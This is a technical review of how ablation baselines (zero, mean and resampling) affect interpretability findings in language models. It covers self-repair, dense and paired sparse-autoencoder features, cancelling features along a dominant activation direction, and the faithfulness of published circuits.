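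Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary training text, in several families of models. They found self-repair widely, but it was generally partial, and for the same head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and described several possible causes.

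The normalisation step just before the output can hide part of the effect of removing a head. Removal tends to shorten the residual stream, so normalisation enlarges everything that remains. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head contributed 0.5, a 2% increase in scale adds about 0.3 to the remaining 14.5, which restores more than half of what was lost. This rescaling happens without any other part of the network responding to the missing head. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

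How often ablation shrinks the residual stream depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream shrank on 90.66% of those tokens under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the model's last layer could raise the correct token's logit even where that head had been supporting it. A researcher who uses zero ablation may therefore mistake the effect of a change in scale for the work of backup components. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the test.

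Another cause is that later components stop counteracting the one that was removed. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, their joint effect is 0.3. When the first is removed, the second no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in the final feed-forward layer to a small number of neurons that behave this way, although the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

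They also speculated that many components use the current state of the residual stream as a rough guess and refine it. Several heads could then perform the same task, and a later head would be a true backup, performing the task only if an earlier one had not.

### Was the opposition already there?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the release of opposition explains self-repair much more generally. On their account, counterweights in the untouched model oppose the core by an amount that depends on the core's signal, and ablation only removes some of what they oppose. Researchers who ablate first and then look for changes see only the end result, which resembles a backup switching on. A single ablation gives one data point, which isn't enough to distinguish a response that changes linearly with the core's signal from one that starts at a threshold.

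The line is their main evidence, and the weights provide some more. For each later unit, they calculated how closely the weights that read the residual stream align with the vector that the core writes. This calculation requires no text. Across the four models, the alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope. But it correlated about as well with the unit's contribution in the untouched model, so it isn't specific evidence for the slope. The same counterweights also appeared in the versions of the models from before instruction training.

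In the units that Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 30%, because they swapped the core's signal, and a swap need not shorten the residual stream. They accept that their check doesn't apply to experiments that delete a component.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that parts of a network oppose each other even without ablation. The paper measured what each layer adds to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, and it went as low as −0.4. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly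 in proportion.

But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, and its self-repair is well known, so opposition between neighbouring layers can't be the general cause of self-repair. Counterweights may sit several layers away from what they oppose, and measuring whole layers would probably miss a counterweight that is a single neuron.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a rival account, in which some components are dormant until others fail. Their main example is the naming task in GPT-2 small. The right name's margin over the wrong name was 2.57, and removing the three heads that mainly supply the right name lowered it by only 0.28. Eight other heads compensated, and removing them along with the first three did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

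Gong and colleagues searched for such backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and ranking the candidates by how much their effect grew. Their method scored 0.941, on a scale where 1 means that every known backup ranked above every other head and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the growth isn't a general response to disturbance. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in measurements of single units in an intact model.

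Ahmad and colleagues tested the same task by varying the dose on two of the main heads. Of the ten documented heads in later layers, seven fitted their line, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were supposed backups. The steepest slope by far, −0.886, belonged to a head already known to suppress names the model is about to output. The steepest among the backups was −0.127. These results are somewhat fragile, since two of the seven slopes were no longer reliable when the researchers left the untouched model out of the fit.

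The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Take a head with an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1. In the untouched model, where the dose is 1, it contributes 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so ablating it has no effect and it looks dormant. It contributes 0.1 at dose 0 and 0.2 at dose −1. Gong and colleagues would see a backup whose effect grew after the main heads failed, while Ahmad and colleagues would see a counterweight that responded all along.

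Only the intermediate doses can distinguish this head from one that truly switches on. The results at those doses favour a steady response for the seven heads on the naming task, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that units with a real threshold could exist elsewhere. Their test also seems hard to apply to the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used, because a dose can only be defined relative to a partner sentence, and most sentences have no natural partner.

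### What the line implies for zeroing

Suppose the line held at every dose. Holding a core unit at any constant gives the two members of a matched pair opposite doses, such as −10 and +10 for zero in the first example, or +0.5 and −0.5 for the dataset mean. The terms $\gamma_r\lambda$ would cancel when averaged over the pair, so a later unit's average contribution would be $o_r$ for any constant, compared with $o_r + \gamma_r$ in the untouched model. Zero, the mean and the least harmful constant would therefore all change the average by $-\gamma_r$, which for a counterweight is a rise that looks like self-repair.

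These baselines can differ in average self-repair only if the response departs from the line, which is most likely when an always-active unit is zeroed. Ahmad and colleagues claim a linear response only for doses between −1 and +1. They tested a few doses below that, down to −7, where most responses had levelled off, and none above +1. Zeroing the unit with values 11 and 9 gives doses of −10 and +10, both outside the tested range. If the response levels off at a different height on each side, the two halves no longer cancel, and the average depends on the baseline.

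All the results from the four larger models also come from one task, at the single position where the model answers "true" or "false", and from later units that the researchers had selected for their vocabulary. The scale is harder to use for a signal with more than two settings, because the dose depends on which two settings the researcher compares. In the invented maze example, the channel's levels are 4, 8 and 12 for targets A, B and C. Zeroing the channel when the agent is after A has a dose of +3 if A is compared with B, and +2 if A is compared with C. Both doses mean that zero exaggerates A.

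## Always-active features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates a model's activation as a sum of feature terms and constants. Setting an SAE feature to zero only removes its term from that sum, whereas setting a neuron to zero directly changes one of the model's own values. The rest of the sum remains, including constants that may keep the model's activation far from zero.

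An SAE takes in the model's activation vector $x$ at one point, usually the residual stream at one token. Its encoder computes a number for each feature, called the feature's code. Its decoder multiplies each code by that feature's fixed direction $d_j$ and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j$$

The function $\sigma$ never outputs a negative number. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$ while keeping most codes at zero. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the same on every input. The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to rebuild.

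Suppose the model's activation along some direction is 10. The decoder bias supplies 7 of this, one feature supplies 2, other features supply 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is error. Zeroing the feature leaves 8, whereas zeroing the model's activation along that direction leaves 0.

Researchers handle the error in two ways. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) subtracts the feature's contribution from the model's original activation, which keeps the error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which drops the error, and measures the damage against a model that runs on the full reconstruction. In the example, the second method would leave 7.6 instead of 8.

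Zeroing every feature at once leaves the decoder bias, which usually isn't the average activation either. If training has found the best value for the bias, the average reconstruction equals the average activation, so

$$\mathbb{E}[x] = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j \mathbb{E}[f_j(x)]\,d_j$$

Setting every code to its mean therefore reproduces the average activation. Setting every code to zero instead gives a result that differs from the average by the sum on the right, and a feature with a high average code can account for a large part of that difference.

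### When zero is the normal value

Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, with a code of 5 each time. Its mean is 0.05, so mean ablation leaves the feature slightly active on every token, at a level it never normally takes. For a linear reader of weight 1, the mean squared change in output is almost the same for both ablations, 0.25 for zero and 0.2475 for the mean. But zero ablation changes the output only on the 1% of tokens where the feature was active, while mean ablation changes it on every token.

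The situation is reversed for a feature whose code stays between 9 and 11, as it was for unit A, because the feature never takes the value zero and its mean lies within its normal range. A feature that is active on half of all tokens, again with a code of 5, falls between these two cases. It is often zero and never at its mean of 2.5, yet setting it to the mean gives a linear reader half the mean squared error that setting it to zero does.

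Few features are active nearly all the time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counted the features active on more than 90% of tokens. In the median SAE of each family, these typically made up 0.02% to 0.04% of all features, which would be three to seven features in an SAE with 16,384. The highest share was 10.18%, in an SAE for a Pythia model.

How often the most active feature is on also depends on the SAE's design. In the median TopK SAE, which allows only a fixed number of active features per token, that feature was on about 60% of the time. In four other designs, the figure was at least 99%.

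An always-active feature may have a label that doesn't show it is always active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled as references to climate change and its impacts that was active on over 96% of tokens. Zeroing it to remove the topic of climate change would alter the model's activation on nearly every token.

### Are dense features real?

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied a broader group of features, which they call dense because they are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers had suspected that dense features were a by-product of SAE training. To test this, Sun and colleagues took the dense features of an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed all the directions these features span from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they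 did the same with an equal number of non-dense features.

The new SAE had far fewer dense features than the original or the control, both with 16,384 features and with 32,768. If the training procedure produced dense features regardless of the data, they should have appeared in the new SAE too. The result shows that dense features come from the model's activations, but not that the model uses them.

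Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also sorted dense features into six roles:

| Role | What the feature follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 with that distance |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering along the feature changes the topic of the model's continuation |
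| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Ablating one pair of features made the model's predictions less spread out |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with the same letter |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | This property predicts well when the feature is active |
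| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

The most unusual role is context binding, in which the same feature seems to stand for a different topic in each text. A language model judged 2% to 5% of the steered continuations unclear for the most successful pairs when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% unclear when it compared them with examples from other texts. The researchers couldn't rule out that the feature has a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

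Fewer than half of the dense features fit any of the six roles. Some of the rest may be mixtures of sparse signals.

The position features show why "off" can be hard to define. Every token has a position, so no value of a position feature means "no position". A value of zero may just indicate another place in the sentence.

### Zeroing one half of a pair

Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues compared each feature with the others, multiplying the cosine similarity of the two features' encoder weights by the cosine similarity of their decoder weights. A feature's score was its highest product. In practice the score was near 1 only when both similarities were near −1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

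The pairs exist because codes can't be negative. If a signal moves in both directions from the decoder bias, one feature has to cover the positive side and another the negative side. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that when the penalty on activity is small, the best SAE uses one feature for a variable that is active less than half the time and two opposed features for a variable that is active more often. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE with signed codes, so that one feature can cover both directions.

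This theory fits dense features active on up to half of tokens. It doesn't explain those active on more than 90% of tokens, which would need a signal that stays almost entirely on one side of the decoder bias.

Zeroing one feature in a pair removes only one side of the signal. Suppose the signal, measured from the decoder bias, is +2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the other half. The first feature has a code of 2 on the first half and 0 on the second, the second feature has the reverse, and each code averages 1.

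| Edit | Signal when it was +2 | Signal when it was −2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 |
| First feature set to zero | 0 | −2 |
| First feature set to its mean | +1 | −1 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Both set to their means | 0 | 0 |

After the first feature is zeroed, a later component can still distinguish the two kinds of input, because one gives 0 and the other −2. A component that responds only to negative values is unaffected by the edit. Setting the first feature to its mean halves the contrast, but it also makes both opposed features active on half of the inputs, and in this example they are never active together without the edit. Removing the signal requires editing both features.

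Ranking features by zeroing them one at a time can therefore underestimate an important signal by splitting it in two. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments. To ablate a nullspace feature, they set the residual stream's value along its direction to the decoder bias's value, which removes both sides of the signal. They also removed the directions of both features in a context-binding pair before steering towards one of them.

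### Important features that don't come back

Two SAEs trained on the same activations, but from different random starting values, learn partly different features. Delisle and Tan tested ten language models and found that, in most of them, the features the model relies on tended not to appear in both SAEs, contrary to what one might expect.

They mainly used TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token. They ranked features by how much zeroing each one raised the model's loss, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some feature in the other SAE was at least 0.7.

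| Model | Share of variance on one direction | All features shared | Top 50 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features picked at random.

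The second column points to the massive activations discussed earlier as the cause. Only a few tokens have them, so their variance across all tokens is very large. For example, if a channel holds 2,557 at the first of 128 tokens and zero at the rest, its variance is about 51,000. If 4,000 other channels each have a standard deviation of 0.3, their variances add up to only 360, so more than 99% of the total variance lies on the first channel. In the ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

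The problem is limited to the very top of the ranking, but researchers usually pick features from there. Among the top 150 features, the sharing rate in GPT-2 was back to 45.8%, and across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation in every model. This helps reconcile the result with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which found that stable features carry most of the signal relevant to predictions and that unstable ones have little individual effect.

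### Features that cancel

An SAE can rebuild PC1 with a single feature pointing along it. It can do equally well with several features that each point partly along PC1 and partly elsewhere, provided the other parts cancel. Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features tiles. Tiles made up about 1% of the features in use in their SAEs, and at most 2.6% of the tiles had a match in another run.

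Suppose the activation is 100 along PC1 and zero in every other direction. Two tiles, each at 60 degrees to PC1, can rebuild it. Each has a code of 100 and contributes 50 along PC1. The first also contributes +86.6 along a perpendicular direction $u$, and the second contributes −86.6, so these parts cancel.

| Features removed | Squared error along PC1 | Squared error along $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
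| One tile | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Both tiles | 10,000 | 0 |

Removing one tile causes as much total error as removing both. Three quarters of that error lies along $u$, where the original activation had no component, so the ablation adds a strong false signal. Zeroing a neuron can similarly activate a reader that is normally inactive.

The choice of $u$ is arbitrary, which explains why training runs disagree. A second SAE could use another direction perpendicular to both $u$ and PC1. Its tiles would have a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the first SAE's tiles, below the threshold of 0.7.

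To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan split each top-50 feature's contribution into the part along PC1 and the part outside it. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing only the outside part caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. In their other models, it caused 71% to 107% as much.

These percentages are weaker evidence for cancellation than they look. An ordinary feature lies almost entirely outside PC1, so removing that part is nearly the same as removing the whole feature. The two Gemma models scored 106% and 107%, although most of their top features recur from run to run.

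Removing many features together is more revealing. These are the increases in loss for the top 50 features in Qwen-2.5-7B:

| | Whole features | Only the part along PC1 | Only the part outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed one at a time, increases added up | 5.504 | 0.276 | 5.072 |
| Removed all at once | 5.652 | 4.433 | 1.982 |

When features are switched off one at a time, almost all the damage comes from removing the parts outside PC1. When they are all switched off at once, most of the damage comes from removing PC1, and removing the parts outside it does much less damage than their separate effects would suggest. The example with two tiles would predict this. A loss that levels off as damage grows could explain the fall in the last column, but not the sixteenfold rise in the middle one.

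Delisle and Tan found further support by changing how they trained the SAE. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their codes are. In the example, the two tiles need codes adding up to 200, while a single feature along PC1 needs only 100, so a penalty on code size should favour the single feature. When they added this penalty in GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and the reconstruction was about as good as before.

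However, features partly aligned with PC1 still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty had mostly caused different training runs to use the same ones. A feature that recurs in every run may therefore still rank highly because of PC1.

### Would another baseline have helped?

Mean ablation didn't solve the problem. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by mean ablation, only 4.0% of the top 50 were shared. This is probably because tiles are active mainly on the few tokens with massive activations, so setting them to their mean over all tokens is almost the same as zeroing them.

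They also tried resampling with three different rules, using values from separate articles and 16 draws for each feature:

- Marginal resampling replaces every code with a random one from the same feature, including zeros.
- Support-preserving resampling leaves zeros alone and replaces positive codes with other positive codes from the same feature.
- Position-stratified resampling also takes the positive codes from a similar token position, with groups such as the first token, the second, or the third and fourth.

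The last column below gives the sharing rate among all the features they evaluated.

| Model | Top 50 shared, marginal | Top 50 shared, support-preserving | Top 50 shared, position-stratified | Evaluated features shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% | 27.5% | 42.5% | 64.9% |
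| Gemma-2-9B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 65.7% |

If a tile is active only on special tokens, the marginal rule nearly always sets it to zero on those tokens. The other two rules give it a value from another time it was active. If its code is usually about 100, the new value will also be about 100, and most of the cancellation remains. In Llama-3.1-8B, the tiles are active almost only at the first token, where massive activations hardly vary, which probably explains the near-complete recovery.

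Matching positions doesn't help in Qwen-2.5-7B. Its massive activations aren't confined to the first token. Without that token, PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance, compared with 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Position therefore doesn't reliably predict which tokens have massive activations, and the replacement code may come from the wrong kind of token.

Support-preserving resampling leaves zeros unchanged, so the ablated feature is still active on exactly the same tokens, and any information carried by when it is active survives. In the example of the opposed pair, the first feature is always either 0 or 2. Resampling would replace each 2 with another 2 and show no effect, even though the feature carries half of the contrast. The method measures how much the size of an active code matters, so a high sharing rate doesn't make it the right test of importance for every feature.

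### Taking the dominant direction out

Delisle and Tan's own remedy, which they call bypass, keeps PC1 out of the SAE altogether. They subtract the activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back before the model continues:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j + P(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $z_j$ is the code of feature $j$, and $P$ projects onto PC1. The model receives the correct value along PC1 no matter which feature a researcher zeroes.

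Sharing among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 73.0% in GPT-2 and from 6.0% to 99.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, the rate was already high and rose only from 87% to 93.5% in one and from 92% to 94.5% in the other. Layers within a model also differ. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 were already shared without bypass.

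Researchers with an existing SAE can get a similar result without retraining by leaving out of the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is above 0.01. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use. Of the new top 50, between 77.5% and 96% had a match in another run. In GPT-2, their average effect on the loss was 0.0130, compared with 0.0966 for the original top 50. Broken cancellation probably caused much of the larger effect that had put the original features at the top.

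The remedy also makes the SAE's accuracy easier to judge. The standard SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. A model running on such a reconstruction has already lost much of its ordinary content before any feature is ablated. Bypass reduced this unexplained variance by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models.

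Neither version tests whether the model needs PC1, because both leave it in place. They also don't make SAEs reproducible in general. When all features were counted, rather than only the top 50, between 44% and 68% were shared, with or without bypass.

A more stable ranking doesn't guarantee useful features either. Delisle and Tan picked five features from each ranking's top 50 and tried to use them to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" while keeping that choice the same when an irrelevant noun changed. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the features aligned with PC1, the success rates were 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 64% to 65% with either ranking.

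Sharing also depends only on the features' directions, and two features with the same direction can be active on different inputs. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of ablations directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, then separately removed its best match from another training run, and counted a success if the two changes in the output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. Some of these pairs had poorly matched directions, so this isn't a pass rate for features that Delisle and Tan would count as shared. But it shows why a test of reproducibility should compare the effects of ablations.

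### Predicting an ablation from a score

Zeroing thousands of features one by one is slow, so researchers often shortlist them with a score based on ordinary activity, such as the correlation between a feature's code and the model's answer. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues examined how well such scores predict the effect of ablating a feature.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature ranked first by a standard importance score changed this to 0.353. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much.

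To compare scores with ablations on the same scale, Guo and colleagues fitted a simple linear probe, a straight line that predicts the answer's log-probability from the activation along the feature's direction at the last token of the prompt. They multiplied the line's slope by the amount that an ablation changes that activation to predict the ablation's effect. They compared this prediction with one based on the model's gradient, the slope of the output at the actual activation, which takes a single backward pass to compute. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and ablated features at every token except the first.

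The probe's predictions failed for both zero and mean ablation, but for different reasons. Suppose a feature is active on the word "Turkey" and inactive at the last token of the sentence. Zeroing the feature doesn't change its value at the last token, so the probe predicts no effect. But attention heads can carry information from "Turkey" to the last token, so the ablation can still change the answer.

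In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted no effect or almost none for 29% to 37% of the selected features, even though the gradient indicated a real effect. In 212 of these 216 cases, the feature was never active at the last token.

Mean ablation largely removes this blind spot because it switches a silent feature on slightly at every token it edits, including the last. The largest source of error is then the difference between the slope fitted across prompts and the model's sensitivity on any one prompt. For example, suppose a feature's activation and the model's output are both 0 on some prompts and both 4 on others, but small changes to the activation around either value don't affect the output. A line fitted to these points has a slope of 1, so the probe predicts that moving the activation from 4 to 3.9 lowers the output by 0.1, when the output actually stays the same. Errors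 of this kind made up 38% to 51% of the total under mean ablation.

For zero ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe's figure is low partly because of the blind spot, since Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of exactly zero as wrong.

An always-active feature is also active at the last token, so the blind spot shouldn't affect it much. The size of the edit is a greater risk, because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and zeroing a feature that never approaches zero is a large change. Guo and colleagues steered the selected features by their maximum activation, which is about the most that zeroing could change them. The gradient's prediction was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of these features, depending on the model. When they steered five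 times as far, it was off by more than half for most of the features.

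## How the baseline changes which parts of a language model look important

A claim about a circuit covers many units at once, because it implies that everything outside the circuit contributes little to the behaviour. Most automated searches find circuits by elimination. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one well-known algorithm, ACDC, does this. ACDC treats the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. It replaces the signals on the edges, measures how much the model's output changes, and removes the edges whose replacement changes the output least. The remaining edges are the circuit.

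Researchers then test the circuit. In a sufficiency test they ablate everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task. In a necessity test they ablate the circuit itself and check whether the model fails. The search and both tests each need a baseline, and the baselines can differ.

The result of a sufficiency test is often called the circuit's faithfulness. The formula in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) is typical:

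$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{ablated}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer, and it is computed three times: with only the circuit intact, with everything ablated, and with nothing ablated. The baseline affects both the circuit's score and the fully ablated score that the formula subtracts.

For example, suppose the full model favours the right answer by 4. When means replace everything outside the circuit, the model favours it by 3, and when means replace everything, the model has no preference, so faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%. When the replacement values come from inputs with a different answer, the model favours the right answer by only 2 with the circuit intact, and favours a wrong answer by 4 with everything replaced. Faithfulness is then (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), again 75%. Some studies instead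 divide the circuit's score by the full model's, which would give 75% with means and 50% with values from the other inputs.

The floor should also come from the same kind of ablation as the circuit's score. The arithmetic study set its floor by ablating every attention head and neuron, but its circuit test left all the heads and the first 16 layers intact, so even an empty circuit could have scored above zero.

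### Replacing many units at once

A sufficiency test usually ablates far more units than a necessity test. The published GPT-2 small circuit for the naming task contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, so testing whether it is sufficient means ablating the other 118.

Suppose $n$ units feed the same linear reader with weight 1. Each has standing level $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and they vary independently. Zeroing all of them causes a mean squared error of

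$$n^2\mu^2 + n\sigma^2$$

The errors from the missing standing levels all point the same way, so they add up before squaring. The errors from the missing variation partly cancel. Mean ablation causes only the second term, and resampling each unit from a separate donor causes twice that term. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, the costs are:

| Units replaced | Zero | Mean | Separate donors |
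|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 118 | 14,042 | 118 | 236 |

Zeroing does twice as much damage as mean ablation for one unit, and 119 times as much for 118 units. In real models, the units' average activations have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the gap would normally grow more slowly. But the choice of baseline can still determine whether a whole circuit passes evaluation, even if it makes little difference for a single head.

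### Three published circuits

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested three circuits from earlier work. They also reviewed seven studies and found that no two made the same set of choices about how to ablate.

The researchers who found the naming circuit reported that it preserved 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its mean over prompts containing random names. This leaves in place some edges that aren't part of the circuit, because heads in the circuit keep all their connections to one another. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the average rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

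Bayat Makou and colleagues later found a similar problem in a task where Pythia models copy a token from earlier in the text. Keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components, instead of only those the search had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The averages for the naming circuit also hid huge differences between prompts, with some prompts scoring over 10,000%. The overall score therefore depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 0.1 on one prompt and 5.9 on another, and the circuit favours it by 3 on both. Averaging first gives a score of 100%, while dividing first gives about 1,525%.

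The score also rose as Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts, and about four were enough to reproduce the reported 87%. They suspected that a mean over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards those names. For a linear reader, a mean over four random prompts does 25% more damage than a mean over a very large sample. The arithmetic is the same as for averaging over four donors.

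Another circuit came from a two-layer model that completes the documentation of a Python function. The circuit scored 58% accuracy, against 56% for the full model, when its discoverers resampled the heads outside it. Its score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues resampled individual edges at the token positions that the circuit specified. The edge-level circuit scored much higher with means in place of resampled values.

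The clearest reversal occurred when Pythia-2.8B had to identify which of three sports a famous athlete plays. The circuit did well when the edges outside it carried their mean values, but its accuracy fell to zero, below the 33% expected from guessing, when they carried values from other prompts. Values from another athlete's prompt push the output toward a particular wrong sport, while mean values don't favor any of the three.

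In the necessity test, by contrast, ablating the sports circuit destroyed performance under both baselines. The original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate everything it needs to give the answer, so the zero result doesn't refute them.

### What a search keeps

In the 2024 study *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits*, zero ablation produced larger circuits than mean ablation. The researchers started at the last layer of GPT-2 small and worked backwards, ablating one component at a time. If ablating a component increased the KL divergence from the original predictions by less than a chosen threshold, they removed it permanently. One task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, such as the "O" in "CEO".

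With mean ablation, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo obtained a model that was 33% smaller, not counting the embedding matrices, and was right on every validation example. Attention heads make up only about a third of the non-embedding parameters, so this meant removing 142 of the 144 heads. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed. If all of that reduction came from heads, they could remove about 86 and had to keep 58. Zero ablation also gave less consistent results from run to run.

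The two surviving heads still depend on the stored averages of the other 142, so they don't fully explain how GPT-2 predicts acronyms. Earlier work had identified eight heads as important for this task, but the pruned models kept only 20% of them on average. The researchers suggest that some heads that matter under resampling can be replaced by their average output, though they note that a few heads account for most of the performance on this task.

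A good search algorithm can score badly if it uses a different baseline from the one used to define the correct circuit. The developers of ACDC tested it and two other algorithms on tiny transformers whose weights had been compiled from a known program. They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed for full performance under zero ablation, but their searches used resampling. Resampling leaves intact any information that is the same on every input, so the searches could drop the edges that carry it without affecting the output, even though the program needs some of that information. All three algorithms got fairly weak results. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using resampling and made the other two algorithms ablate edges, as ACDC did. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

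However, searches can find different circuits for the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC 75 times on the copying task, varying how common the input tokens were. The circuits had different edges, even when the token frequency stayed the same. Yet edges found at one frequency generally worked at the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To show that a baseline changed a circuit, researchers need to check that circuits differ more between baselines than between repeated searches with the same baseline.

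### One head, two answers

In May 2026, a researcher working alone on a consumer graphics card nearly published a circuit that depended on zero ablation. The researcher had trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds when a token repeats. Such a feature is useful for induction, the task of the induction heads mentioned earlier. The researcher then ablated attention heads in the same layer one at a time, on 2,000 sequences with a repeated token, to find which head drives the feature.

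| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, head set to zero | Change in the feature, head set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looked like the source of the feature under zero ablation, but under mean ablation, ablating any one head didn't reduce the feature at all. For another feature, which responds to parallel or repeated phrasing, ablating head 6 reduced it by about 30% under both baselines.

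The researcher attributed the disagreement to the fact that the heads never output zero in training. A simpler explanation may be that head 3 adds a constant amount to the feature on every token, and only zeroing removes that amount.

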